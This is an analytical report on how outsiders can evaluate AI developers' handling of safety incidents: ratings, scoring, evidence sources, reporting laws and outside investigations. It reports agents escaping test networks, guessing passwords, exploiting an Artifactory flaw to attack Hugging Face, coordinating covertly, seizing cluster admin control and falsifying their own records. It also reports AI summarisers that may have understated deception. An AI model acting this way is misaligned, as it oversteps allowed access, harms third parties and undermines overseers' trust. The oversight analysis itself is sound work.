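Two published ratings partly overlap with these criteria. One is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It scores the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

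The part on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, is the most relevant to incidents. The median score for that part was 20%. More than half of the companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. Nvidia's 75% for escalation procedures is unusually high by comparison. But Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do.

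The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to rating how companies respond to incidents. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. One new indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", covers publicly reported incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded to each. Another covers companies' commitments and track records on reporting serious incidents to governments and other developers.

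The experts graded whole domains, so the published results contain no grade for either indicator:

| Company | Current harms (includes incidents and responses) | Information sharing (includes incident reporting) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D− | D− |
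| Mistral | F | D− |

These grades are weak evidence about incident handling. The domain on current harms has nine indicators, including benchmark results, watermarking and military use, and each expert decided how much weight to give them, so OpenAI's C could reflect a poor response to incidents or something else. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the summer's breaches became public.

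The incident indicator also combines a company's record of public incidents with the quality of its responses, so it can penalise candour just as a count of database entries can. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that poor transparency can be hard to tell from poor practice. The index would be more useful to customers and regulators if it graded responses separately.

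### Why a good plan doesn't show a good response

Companies write plans before they know what will go wrong, and may never use them. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP had a spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico that US regulators had approved. It listed walruses among the sensitive local wildlife, although none live there, and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert. Somebody who checked only that the plan had a section on wildlife and a list of experts would have found nothing wrong.

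An AI developer's plan can also be too vague to break. For example, a company that says it may consider a pause can continue development without violating its plan. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision.

Plans are still worth having. Nelson and colleagues recommend practising them, and a rehearsal can expose an out-of-date phone number before anyone needs it. Evaluators can also compare the response with a specific plan. If the developer promised in its plan that a named team would warn victims within a day, and its messages show that nobody called for a week, the plan helps prove the failure. But a company with a thin plan can respond well, and if it does, it shouldn't lose marks on these criteria.

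### Scoring an incident

As an illustration only, an evaluator could mark each criterion as met, not met or unknown, then calculate the share met twice, first counting every unknown as not met and then counting every unknown as met. If a developer met four criteria and failed two, and outsiders cannot judge the other two, its score lies between 4 ÷ 8 = 50% and (4 + 2) ÷ 8 = 75%.

The score is a range so that it includes the unknown criteria. Leaving them out would be simpler and would give the developer 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, but a company could then score 100% by publishing evidence about the one criterion it had met and hiding everything else. With the range, that company scores between 12.5% and 100%, which shows how little outsiders know.

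Ranges sometimes rightly prevent a ranking. A developer that met five criteria and failed three scores exactly 62.5%. Evaluators can't rank it above or below the developer with a range of 50–75% until more evidence about the latter comes out.

An evaluator should lean towards the bottom of the range of possible scores when a developer has the relevant records and refuses to share them. Companies have more reason to withhold bad evidence than good, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies under examination still have considerable control over what outsiders can see. The case for scoring low in the range is weaker if the developer has a convincing reason for refusing, such as a victim's privacy or a police investigation.

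Marking a criterion as met or not met loses detail. A developer whose own monitoring found a breach after two months did better than one that heard about it from a reporter, but both might fail on detection. Evaluators should decide what counts as "soon" before they look at a case, and publish the evidence and reasoning for every mark, as Stelling and colleagues did for all 780 of theirs. It would also help if two people marked each case separately and reported where they disagreed.

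Nobody could do this for all the tens of thousands of incidents that AI companies are investigating. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, many come from tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic encourage such behaviour, and most are not known to have caused tangible harm. Evaluators should concentrate on the most serious incidents, but also ask for a random sample of the rest so that they don't depend on the developer's judgement of which incidents were minor.

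### Weights, and failures that nothing offsets

Counting the criteria equally is itself a choice, and people who need the score for different purposes may prefer other weights. Suppose the developer in the example failed on detection and notification, and that deliberation and investigation are the two unknowns. A customer might count notification three times, and a regulator might do the same with investigation:

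| Weighting | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria count once | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Notification counts three times | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Investigation counts three times | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |

The customer's range is lower because the developer failed at what the customer cares about most. The regulator's range is wider because it can't yet see what it cares about most, which is a good reason to demand the investigation file. Both should choose their weights before looking at the case, so that they can't adjust them to favour a particular company. Equal weights are a sensible default, since no study has shown which of the eight criteria best predicts how a developer will handle its next incident.

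Some failures should not be offset by good marks on other criteria. A developer that met seven criteria but deliberately hid a breach from its victims would score 87.5%, yet no hospital should trust it with patient records. The same applies to a developer that knowingly lets a dangerous activity continue, destroys evidence, lies to investigators or punishes an employee for raising a warning. Lying and destroying evidence also cast doubt on the marks for other criteria, because much of the evidence for those marks came from the developer. An evaluator who finds such a failure should report it ahead of the score, or give no score.

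Because the consequences are severe, applying this rule requires strong evidence of intent. An unproven allegation in a lawsuit isn't enough. An honest mistake, such as missing a breach for months, counts toward the ordinary score instead. Delaying a warning is defensible if the police asked for the delay so they could catch whoever was directing the agent, the request is on record, and the developer warns the victim as soon as the police allow it.

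## Evidence an outsider can use without press coverage

Outsiders can get some of the evidence a developer holds about an incident from the company's publications, suppliers and staff, and from victims, courts and legislators. Each source is much better for some of the eight criteria than for others.

### What the developer publishes

The post-incident report is the obvious place to start, because it is often the only source that covers the whole response. It is most useful for assessing investigation and correction, since usually only the developer can replay the incident or retrain the model. It is least useful for assessing escalation and deliberation, because companies tend to write "we decided" without saying who made the decision or who objected.

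Denials in these reports need careful reading. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that an agent may have had permission to change software even if the victim found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped. Similarly, if investigators found no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, that doesn't mean nothing left the network. An evaluator should ask what the company searched, and whether the search would have found the problem if it existed.

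A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. A risk report covers the dangers of a company's models more broadly. Both can help an outsider check whether a developer has corrected a problem. If a developer promised in March to stop its model guessing passwords, the next system card should report a test for that behavior. But the developer chooses which tests to run and describe, and a system card published at launch can't cover an incident that happens the following week.

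The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI usually called SB 53, makes these documents somewhat more reliable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and they can do so in a system card. The state can fine them for materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. However, the law doesn't require the summaries to mention past incidents.

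SB 53 also requires these companies to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. An evaluator can compare that framework with what the companies did.

If a developer had to take a service offline, its status page, where it lists outages, can help show when the incident was contained. Status pages are meant to tell customers whether the product works, so they will probably show nothing unusual if an agent breaks into someone else's server while the chatbot runs normally.

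Archived web pages are good evidence on disclosure. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies, which anyone can compare to find edits that a company didn't announce. In January 2024, The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had dropped an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, in a rewrite that the company presented as making them clearer. The archive saves pages irregularly, so two copies may show only that a change happened in a given month. Evaluators should save their own copy on the day an announcement comes out.

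### What victims and suppliers publish

An outsider can use a victim's logs to check the developer's dates for detection, containment and notification. The victim is also the best source on whether the warning it received was useful. But it may want to play down its weak security, or to exaggerate its losses if it plans to sue.

Victims can also make honest mistakes. According to Dubach, Hugging Face later corrected its description of how long the intrusion lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. Someone who confused the two would be wrong by about two days when judging how fast anyone contained the intrusion.

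A supplier often knows exactly when it warned the developer, which helps an outsider assess how the developer escalated the problem. Irregular, for example, said it told the AI companies about the breaches in late July. But a supplier usually wants to keep the developer as a customer, and it may share the blame for the fault.

Public vulnerability records, such as the CVE catalogue of software flaws, show which versions of a program have a flaw and often link to the maker's notice about a fix. They can support a developer's account of how its agent escaped. Dubach reports that OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that fetches software packages. He also reports that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, described working with OpenAI on the flaw. But patching that flaw does not make the model less likely to look for another. An agent that guesses a password,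 as Gemini did, may also leave no vulnerability record.

### Courts and legislatures

Court filings can be the best source on how a company made its decisions, because courts can force it to hand over internal messages. But a complaint contains only one side's claims. When a judge refuses to dismiss a case early, the judge has usually assumed the claims are true to decide whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Emails filed as exhibits and answers under oath are much stronger evidence, although each side's lawyers choose which ones to emphasise. Many cases settle before this material becomes public.

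Testimony to a legislature can reveal who knew what, and a witness who knowingly lies to the US Congress can face prosecution. Lawyers prepare witnesses carefully, so the exact wording matters. An executive who says "I'm not aware of any earlier incident" leaves open whether the security team knew of one. Written answers after the hearing are often more specific, because the witness has had time to ask colleagues.

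Legislators' letters are most useful as lists of missing facts. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, asks OpenAI when its safety committee learned of the breaches, which bears directly on escalation. The letter also makes allegations, and its footnotes cite METR's report, a newspaper article, and a comment thread on the discussion site Hacker News. A senator's signature doesn't add evidence, so an evaluator should follow the footnotes and judge each allegation by its source.

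### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders that managers received a warning and ignored it. Documents make their accounts much more credible. Frances Haugen's claims about Facebook in 2021 were hard to dismiss because she had copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion.

An employee may have seen only part of the decision or may have a grievance against the manager who made it. Hindsight bias can make employees remember being more certain than they were. Staff who thought the decision was reasonable have little reason to contact anyone, so outsiders hear mostly from critics.

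A whistleblower's claim can be useful even if nobody can verify it. Blumenthal's letter mentions an OpenAI employee who reportedly told *Time* that related incidents had been happening for a while. The remark is too vague to count as evidence about any one incident, but the senator used it to request a list of all of them.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but the law doesn't list journalists. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department would have to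 rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Outsiders won't normally see this material, but an investigator with access to it could find out when the board learned of a problem, which is often the hardest part of escalation to establish.

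### What the reporting laws reveal

Laws that require developers to report incidents give the public very little information in practice, even though the company has to tell a government within a fixed time whether or not a journalist asks.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

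- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

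A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Senator Scott Wiener's office, which promoted the bill, had listed major cyberattacks among the incidents that companies would have to report. But under the law as passed, a cyberattack that physically injures nobody generally has to do more than $1 billion of damage to count as a reportable incident, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way described above. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet this very high threshold.

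New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there were no reports under it as of December 2026.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold for reporting. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents, including a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, adds deadlines for companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign, but the Act's reporting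 duty applies whether or not a company signs.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and 2025 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
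| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2027 | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2028 | No duty on the AI Office to publish individual reports |

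The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the breaches of summer 2026 much better than California's definition does. But it's debatable whether the European rules cover an unreleased model that its developer is still testing. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities once the Act's rules for those systems apply.

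When each deadline starts matters as much as its length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company can avoid triggering the deadline by not looking for incidents. New York's 72 hours can begin before the company has formally decided that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying that decision.

Even someone who could read a California report might learn little from it. The reporting form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The date could help an evaluator judge how quickly the developer detected the incident, if the evaluator also knew when the developer discovered it. The answers wouldn't show who heard the first warning, when the victim was warned, or what the developer changed. The European code asks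 for more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, but those reports also go to officials.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that the company has already found the root cause. California and New York largely avoid this problem by requiring so little information. Both let developers amend their reports when they learn more, but neither requires them to, so an early mistake could remain on file.

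The biggest limitation is that nobody can get California's incident reports through public-records requests, although the state can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must instead produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information, and the first wasn't due before 2027. If a report covers only two or three incidents, it may have to be very vague to avoid identifying the companies. New York's law has a similar exemption, but it lets the new office consider requiring companies to report or publish more after an incident, so the office's rules deserve attention.

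Enforcement is also weak. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state can't systematically verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fine doesn't apply to them.

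After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would help with detection, but it wouldn't by itself give outsiders more evidence. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's unfinished tasks.

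For now, an evaluator can't treat the absence of a public report as a sign that nothing happened. An outsider can't tell whether the developer had no incidents, had one below the reporting threshold, filed a confidential report, or broke the law by not reporting one.

### Building a timeline

Since no single source is enough, the evaluator has to combine them. A simple method has six steps:

1. **Build a dated timeline.** Give the date of each event and, separately, the date on which outsiders learned of it.
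2. **Mark what the developer knew, or could reasonably have found out, at each date.** This guards against hindsight bias.
3. **Attribute every claim to its source.** Dubach labels claims as confirmed, assessed (a named source's interpretation, with its evidence), unknown or corrected. It helps to add "claimed", for a statement with no evidence behind it yet.
4. **Look for a second source with a different interest.** A victim's logs can confirm a developer's date, but a news article that repeats the developer's post can't.
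5. **List what is missing**, and who is likely to have it.
6. **Return later to check promises.** Put each deadline in a calendar when the developer announces it.

Checking a source's interests takes care because people change jobs. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the report wrong, but a reader who wants a source independent of all three organizations would need to know about them.

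Here is the method applied to an invented incident, in which a developer tests an agent that is supposed to stay on a closed network:

| Date | Event | Source, and when it became public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent logs in to a parcel company's server | Parcel company's logs, 2 April | Confirmed |
| 5 March | An engineer asks in a staff chat whether the agent is online | Former employee's statement, 9 June | Claimed |
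| 11 March | The developer shuts down the test | Developer's post, 20 March; the parcel company's logs show no activity after this date | Confirmed |
| 16 March | The parcel company receives a warning | Parcel company's copy of the email, 2 April; the developer's post says only "promptly" | Confirmed |
| 20 March | The developer announces that the agent reached one outside system, and promises a new network filter by 30 June | Developer's post, the same day | Number later changed |
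| 13–15 April | The developer changes "one" to "three" without a note | Archived copies from 13 and 15 April | Confirmed |

The developer's response looks fairly good from its post alone, which describes a shutdown, a warning and a promised fix, but worse when the other sources are included. The parcel company did not get its warning until five days after the shutdown, and the unannounced edit is a clear failure on disclosure.

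If the former employee's statement is true, someone noticed the problem within two days, so detection was better than the developer's own account suggests. But another six days passed before the shutdown. If the message never reached anyone who could stop the test, escalation failed. If a manager read it on 5 March and decided to wait, the fault is probably in deliberation or containment. The statement doesn't show which happened, so the evaluator should find out who read the message before marking any of those criteria.

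The list of missing facts would also include when the developer identified the parcel company, since any delay in notification should be measured from that date, and when it learned of the other two systems. If it knew about them on 20 March, the first post was false. If it found them in April, the post was an honest mistake and the fault lies in how the developer corrected it. Somebody should also check on 1 July whether the network filter is in place and whether there is evidence that it works.

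### When silence should count against a developer

The hypothetical developer might refuse to answer any of these questions. Economists have long argued that buyers should treat such silence as bad news, because a seller with good evidence would show it. That reasoning works only if showing the evidence takes little money or effort and nothing else prevents it.

A lawsuit can make a developer's refusal to share records almost useless as evidence, as some invented figures show. Suppose an evaluator thinks a developer is equally likely to have good or poor handling, and asks for its internal timeline. If 30% of developers with good handling would refuse, compared with 80% of those with poor handling, a refusal lowers the chance of good handling from 50% to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%. If a lawsuit is under way and lawyers persuade 90% of the good handlers and 95% of the poor ones to refuse,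 a refusal lowers the chance only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.95), or about 49%.

An evaluator therefore needs to ask whether a developer that had handled the incident well would also have stayed silent. There are three common reasons for silence, and the evaluator should treat each differently.

A developer can have a good security reason to withhold the details of a flaw that attackers could still use. That reason gets much weaker once a fix is available and users have had time to install it. Security researchers often wait about 90 days before they publish a flaw, so that is a reasonable time to ask again. It's hard to see a security reason for withholding the date the developer discovered the incident.

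Privacy can justify leaving out victims' names and the contents of their files, but rarely the number of victims or when the developer warned them. Google, for example, may have had good reason not to name the three companies that Gemini entered, but that reason doesn't justify its refusal to identify the version of the model.

Silence is hardest to judge when a company attributes it to litigation, because lawyers may tell even a blameless company to say nothing, and lawsuits can go on for years. Evaluators can still ask whether the company has preserved its records and given them to a regulator or the court. A lawsuit is a poor excuse for silence in the weeks before it was filed.

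A developer's explanation for withholding information is more convincing if it specifies what is being withheld and for how long. SB 53 requires companies that redact their published frameworks or transparency reports to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and to keep the full version for five years. An evaluator could expect the same of a voluntary post-incident report. A report that includes the statement "We have withheld the network address of a victim at its request" is much better than one that leaves out how the agent got in without explanation.

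Sometimes evidence is missing because the developer never recorded it. This is a failure if a competent company would have kept such a record, for example a log of what its agent did on the internet. An evaluator shouldn't expect a detailed record from an engineer who spent ten minutes disconnecting a server at 3 a.m., but a short note the next morning would be reasonable. If the developer deleted records after learning of the incident, the evaluator needs to find out whether the deletion was deliberate, because destroying evidence is one of the failures that good marks elsewhere can't offset.

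A developer's silence also counts less against it if nobody has asked it for the missing facts. Before marking the developer down, an evaluator should send it a list of those facts, give it a reasonable deadline and publish any answer.

### Where journalism is still needed

Outsiders might never have learned about Google's and Meta's breaches, or OpenAI's internal debate about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, if reporters had not revealed them. The companies did not have to include any of these facts in a system card or a public incident report.

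Reporters can protect a source, compare several employees' accounts and put a specific allegation to the company. An evaluator should look at how the company answers. Later evidence can contradict a precise denial, such as "our security team did not know before 20 July", but not a general statement such as "we take safety seriously".

It's worth finding the article that first reported a fact and checking what evidence the reporter had. Internal documents are better than anonymous recollections, and several people with direct knowledge are better than one secondhand source.

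A good article can also lead to better evidence. After The Wall Street Journal reported on Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI confirmed some of the facts in its letter to Canada's AI minister. The evaluator can cite the letter for those facts and rely on the newspaper only for what OpenAI hasn't confirmed, such as how the employees argued.

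## Outside investigations: access, scope and control over publication

AI developers have started letting outsiders read records that reporters can't get. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face intrusion, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team much the same access as its own risk staff have. People usually call such inquiries independent, but their arrangements can be very different.

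### What to check

It is more useful to ask six narrower questions than to ask whether an investigation was independent:

- Who chose the investigators?
- Who paid them, in money or in kind?
- Who set the questions and the dates?
- What could they see, and whom could they interview?
- Who could remove material or block publication?
- Does their access to the next incident depend on the company's goodwill?

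The questions investigators are asked and the dates they cover probably matter most, because readers can't easily see what a narrow scope leaves out, whereas a redaction usually leaves a gap or a note. For example, if a company asks investigators only what its agent did in the second week of May, their report can be accurate and still omit that a manager ignored a warning in April.

The access investigators need depends on what they are trying to find out. According to The Decoder, outsiders would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or recreate the situation, and interview staff to answer METR's July questions about a misbehaving agent. The models and transcripts show what the agents did. To judge the company's response, investigators mostly need interviews and internal messages. Employees are more likely to speak freely in interviews if no manager is present.

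A veto over publication lets the company stop a whole report, while a redaction right lets it remove parts. The difference can be small if the company may redact whatever it likes. It helps if the company and the investigators agree beforehand on narrow categories of information that the company can remove, and if the investigators can say publicly that a redaction went too far.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

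Three people carried out the inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They describe their terms unusually fully in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August:

| | Terms of the inquiry |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
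| Time on site | Six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Questions | Seven, about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Dates in scope | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI; nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later |
| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning |
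| Staff | OpenAI employees answered questions and collected data |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except a general description of the scope and terms |

OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. The investigators then asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back to clarify this and run more experiments. After they wrote in their second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts and invited them back again.

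The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term in many of the agents' messages, meant a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that was handing out work to hundreds of others. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, they might well have published the mistake.

Even in six days, the investigators couldn't read everything. Three people reading ten hours a day and doing nothing else would have had about eight minutes for each transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". *How good are slop-vestigators*, a post about testing how well AI models can do this kind of work, reports that Greenblatt called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation".

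Using AI agents also raised a problem of independence that the six questions don't cover. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. A passage from their report, quoted in the comments on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, gives an example of what could go wrong. During the incident, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to check the summary, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no specific evidence that either agent had understated the deception on purpose, but an inquiry that relies on such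 summaries can miss things even if the company hides nothing.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model in the incident, an unreleased one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a defensible security decision for a model that has just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't replay the incident with changed instructions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to see what the model would have done.

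### What OpenAI removed

The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

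That assurance is valuable, but it covers only redactions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Many of those changes were probably improvements, since OpenAI's staff knew its systems better than the investigators did. But readers can't tell which changes corrected an error and which made an accurate passage sound milder. Publishing the company's comments next to the investigators' replies would solve this, as some scientific journals do with peer reviews.

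### Why the inquiry doesn't assess OpenAI's handling

The scope of the outside investigation excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned corrections, the earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

No one should therefore cite METR's report as a finding that OpenAI responded well or badly. The report is good evidence about what the agents did and when. For example, it dates the start of the main message board to the evening of 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. But the seven questions didn't cover when an OpenAI employee first saw a warning or whom that person told, and an evaluator would also need to know both to work out how long detection and escalation took.

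The inquiry counts in OpenAI's favour on one of the eight criteria, the quality of its investigation. The company gave outside investigators access while its own staff were still working out what had happened, and provided more data when the investigators said the first set wasn't good enough. It would deserve more credit if it had also let them examine its own decisions.

### The dispute over its independence

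Some readers thought METR shouldn't have called the inquiry independent. On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter complained that the team was far too small and that OpenAI had kept it away from the most alarming events, including agents gaining administrator control of OpenAI's computing clusters. Another argued that because OpenAI had the power to redact, and could refuse to invite METR or anyone else next time if it disliked the result, it could take credit for an independent investigation without having faced one. This commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

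A third commenter thought METR should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI wouldn't show it how the agents' coordination had begun. METR had some bargaining power, because a public withdrawal would have embarrassed OpenAI. But withdrawing would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account, and another commenter said METR's report, despite its limits, was much better than that.

The investigators had already conceded part of the criticism. METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators still stand by their claims and their conclusions on the questions they were asked, and they say OpenAI was very forthcoming.

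This admission is more informative than a bare statement that nobody interfered. It suggests that readers should trust the report's claims about the agents more than its emphasis. There is little sign that the investigators toned down their conclusions about the agents, since they describe hundreds of agents attacking another company and some trying to falsify their own records. Cotra was blunter in a personal essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident "a major warning shot".

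Money is a smaller concern. METR relies on donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. The $400,000 in free model use is less than 1% of that, so METR could probably pay for the models itself, but donations can't buy access to OpenAI's transcripts.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis either, because the transcripts are still private. By contrast, when another group of researchers found OpenAI agents using an obscure German wiki as a message board, they published the logs with their report. *How good are slop-vestigators* could therefore test whether AI models would reach the same findings from the same data.

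### Better terms at Anthropic

The next arrangement gave METR more freedom. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication of assessments, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

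Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six evaluators' work.

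Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. These terms are much better than OpenAI's in August. Because Anthropic's terms also cover its practices, METR could in principle examine how the company responded to an incident, including who heard a warning and what they did about it.

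Few other evaluators will get such terms. Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the first level. A group described as an "independent evaluator" could therefore still need permission to publish, so readers should check its level before relying on its report.

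Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But it chooses them, and the published terms don't oblige it to keep them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

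In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out another difference. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, he said, but six people can't audit a leading AI developer because they'll spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He may be too pessimistic, since a team investigating one incident doesn't need to read everything. But he is right that a team of six can't guarantee it would notice an incident nobody had told it about.

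### How much a redaction can hide

On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic gave METR internal data to analyse and let it interview employees over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR described its access to the data as unprecedented, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates.

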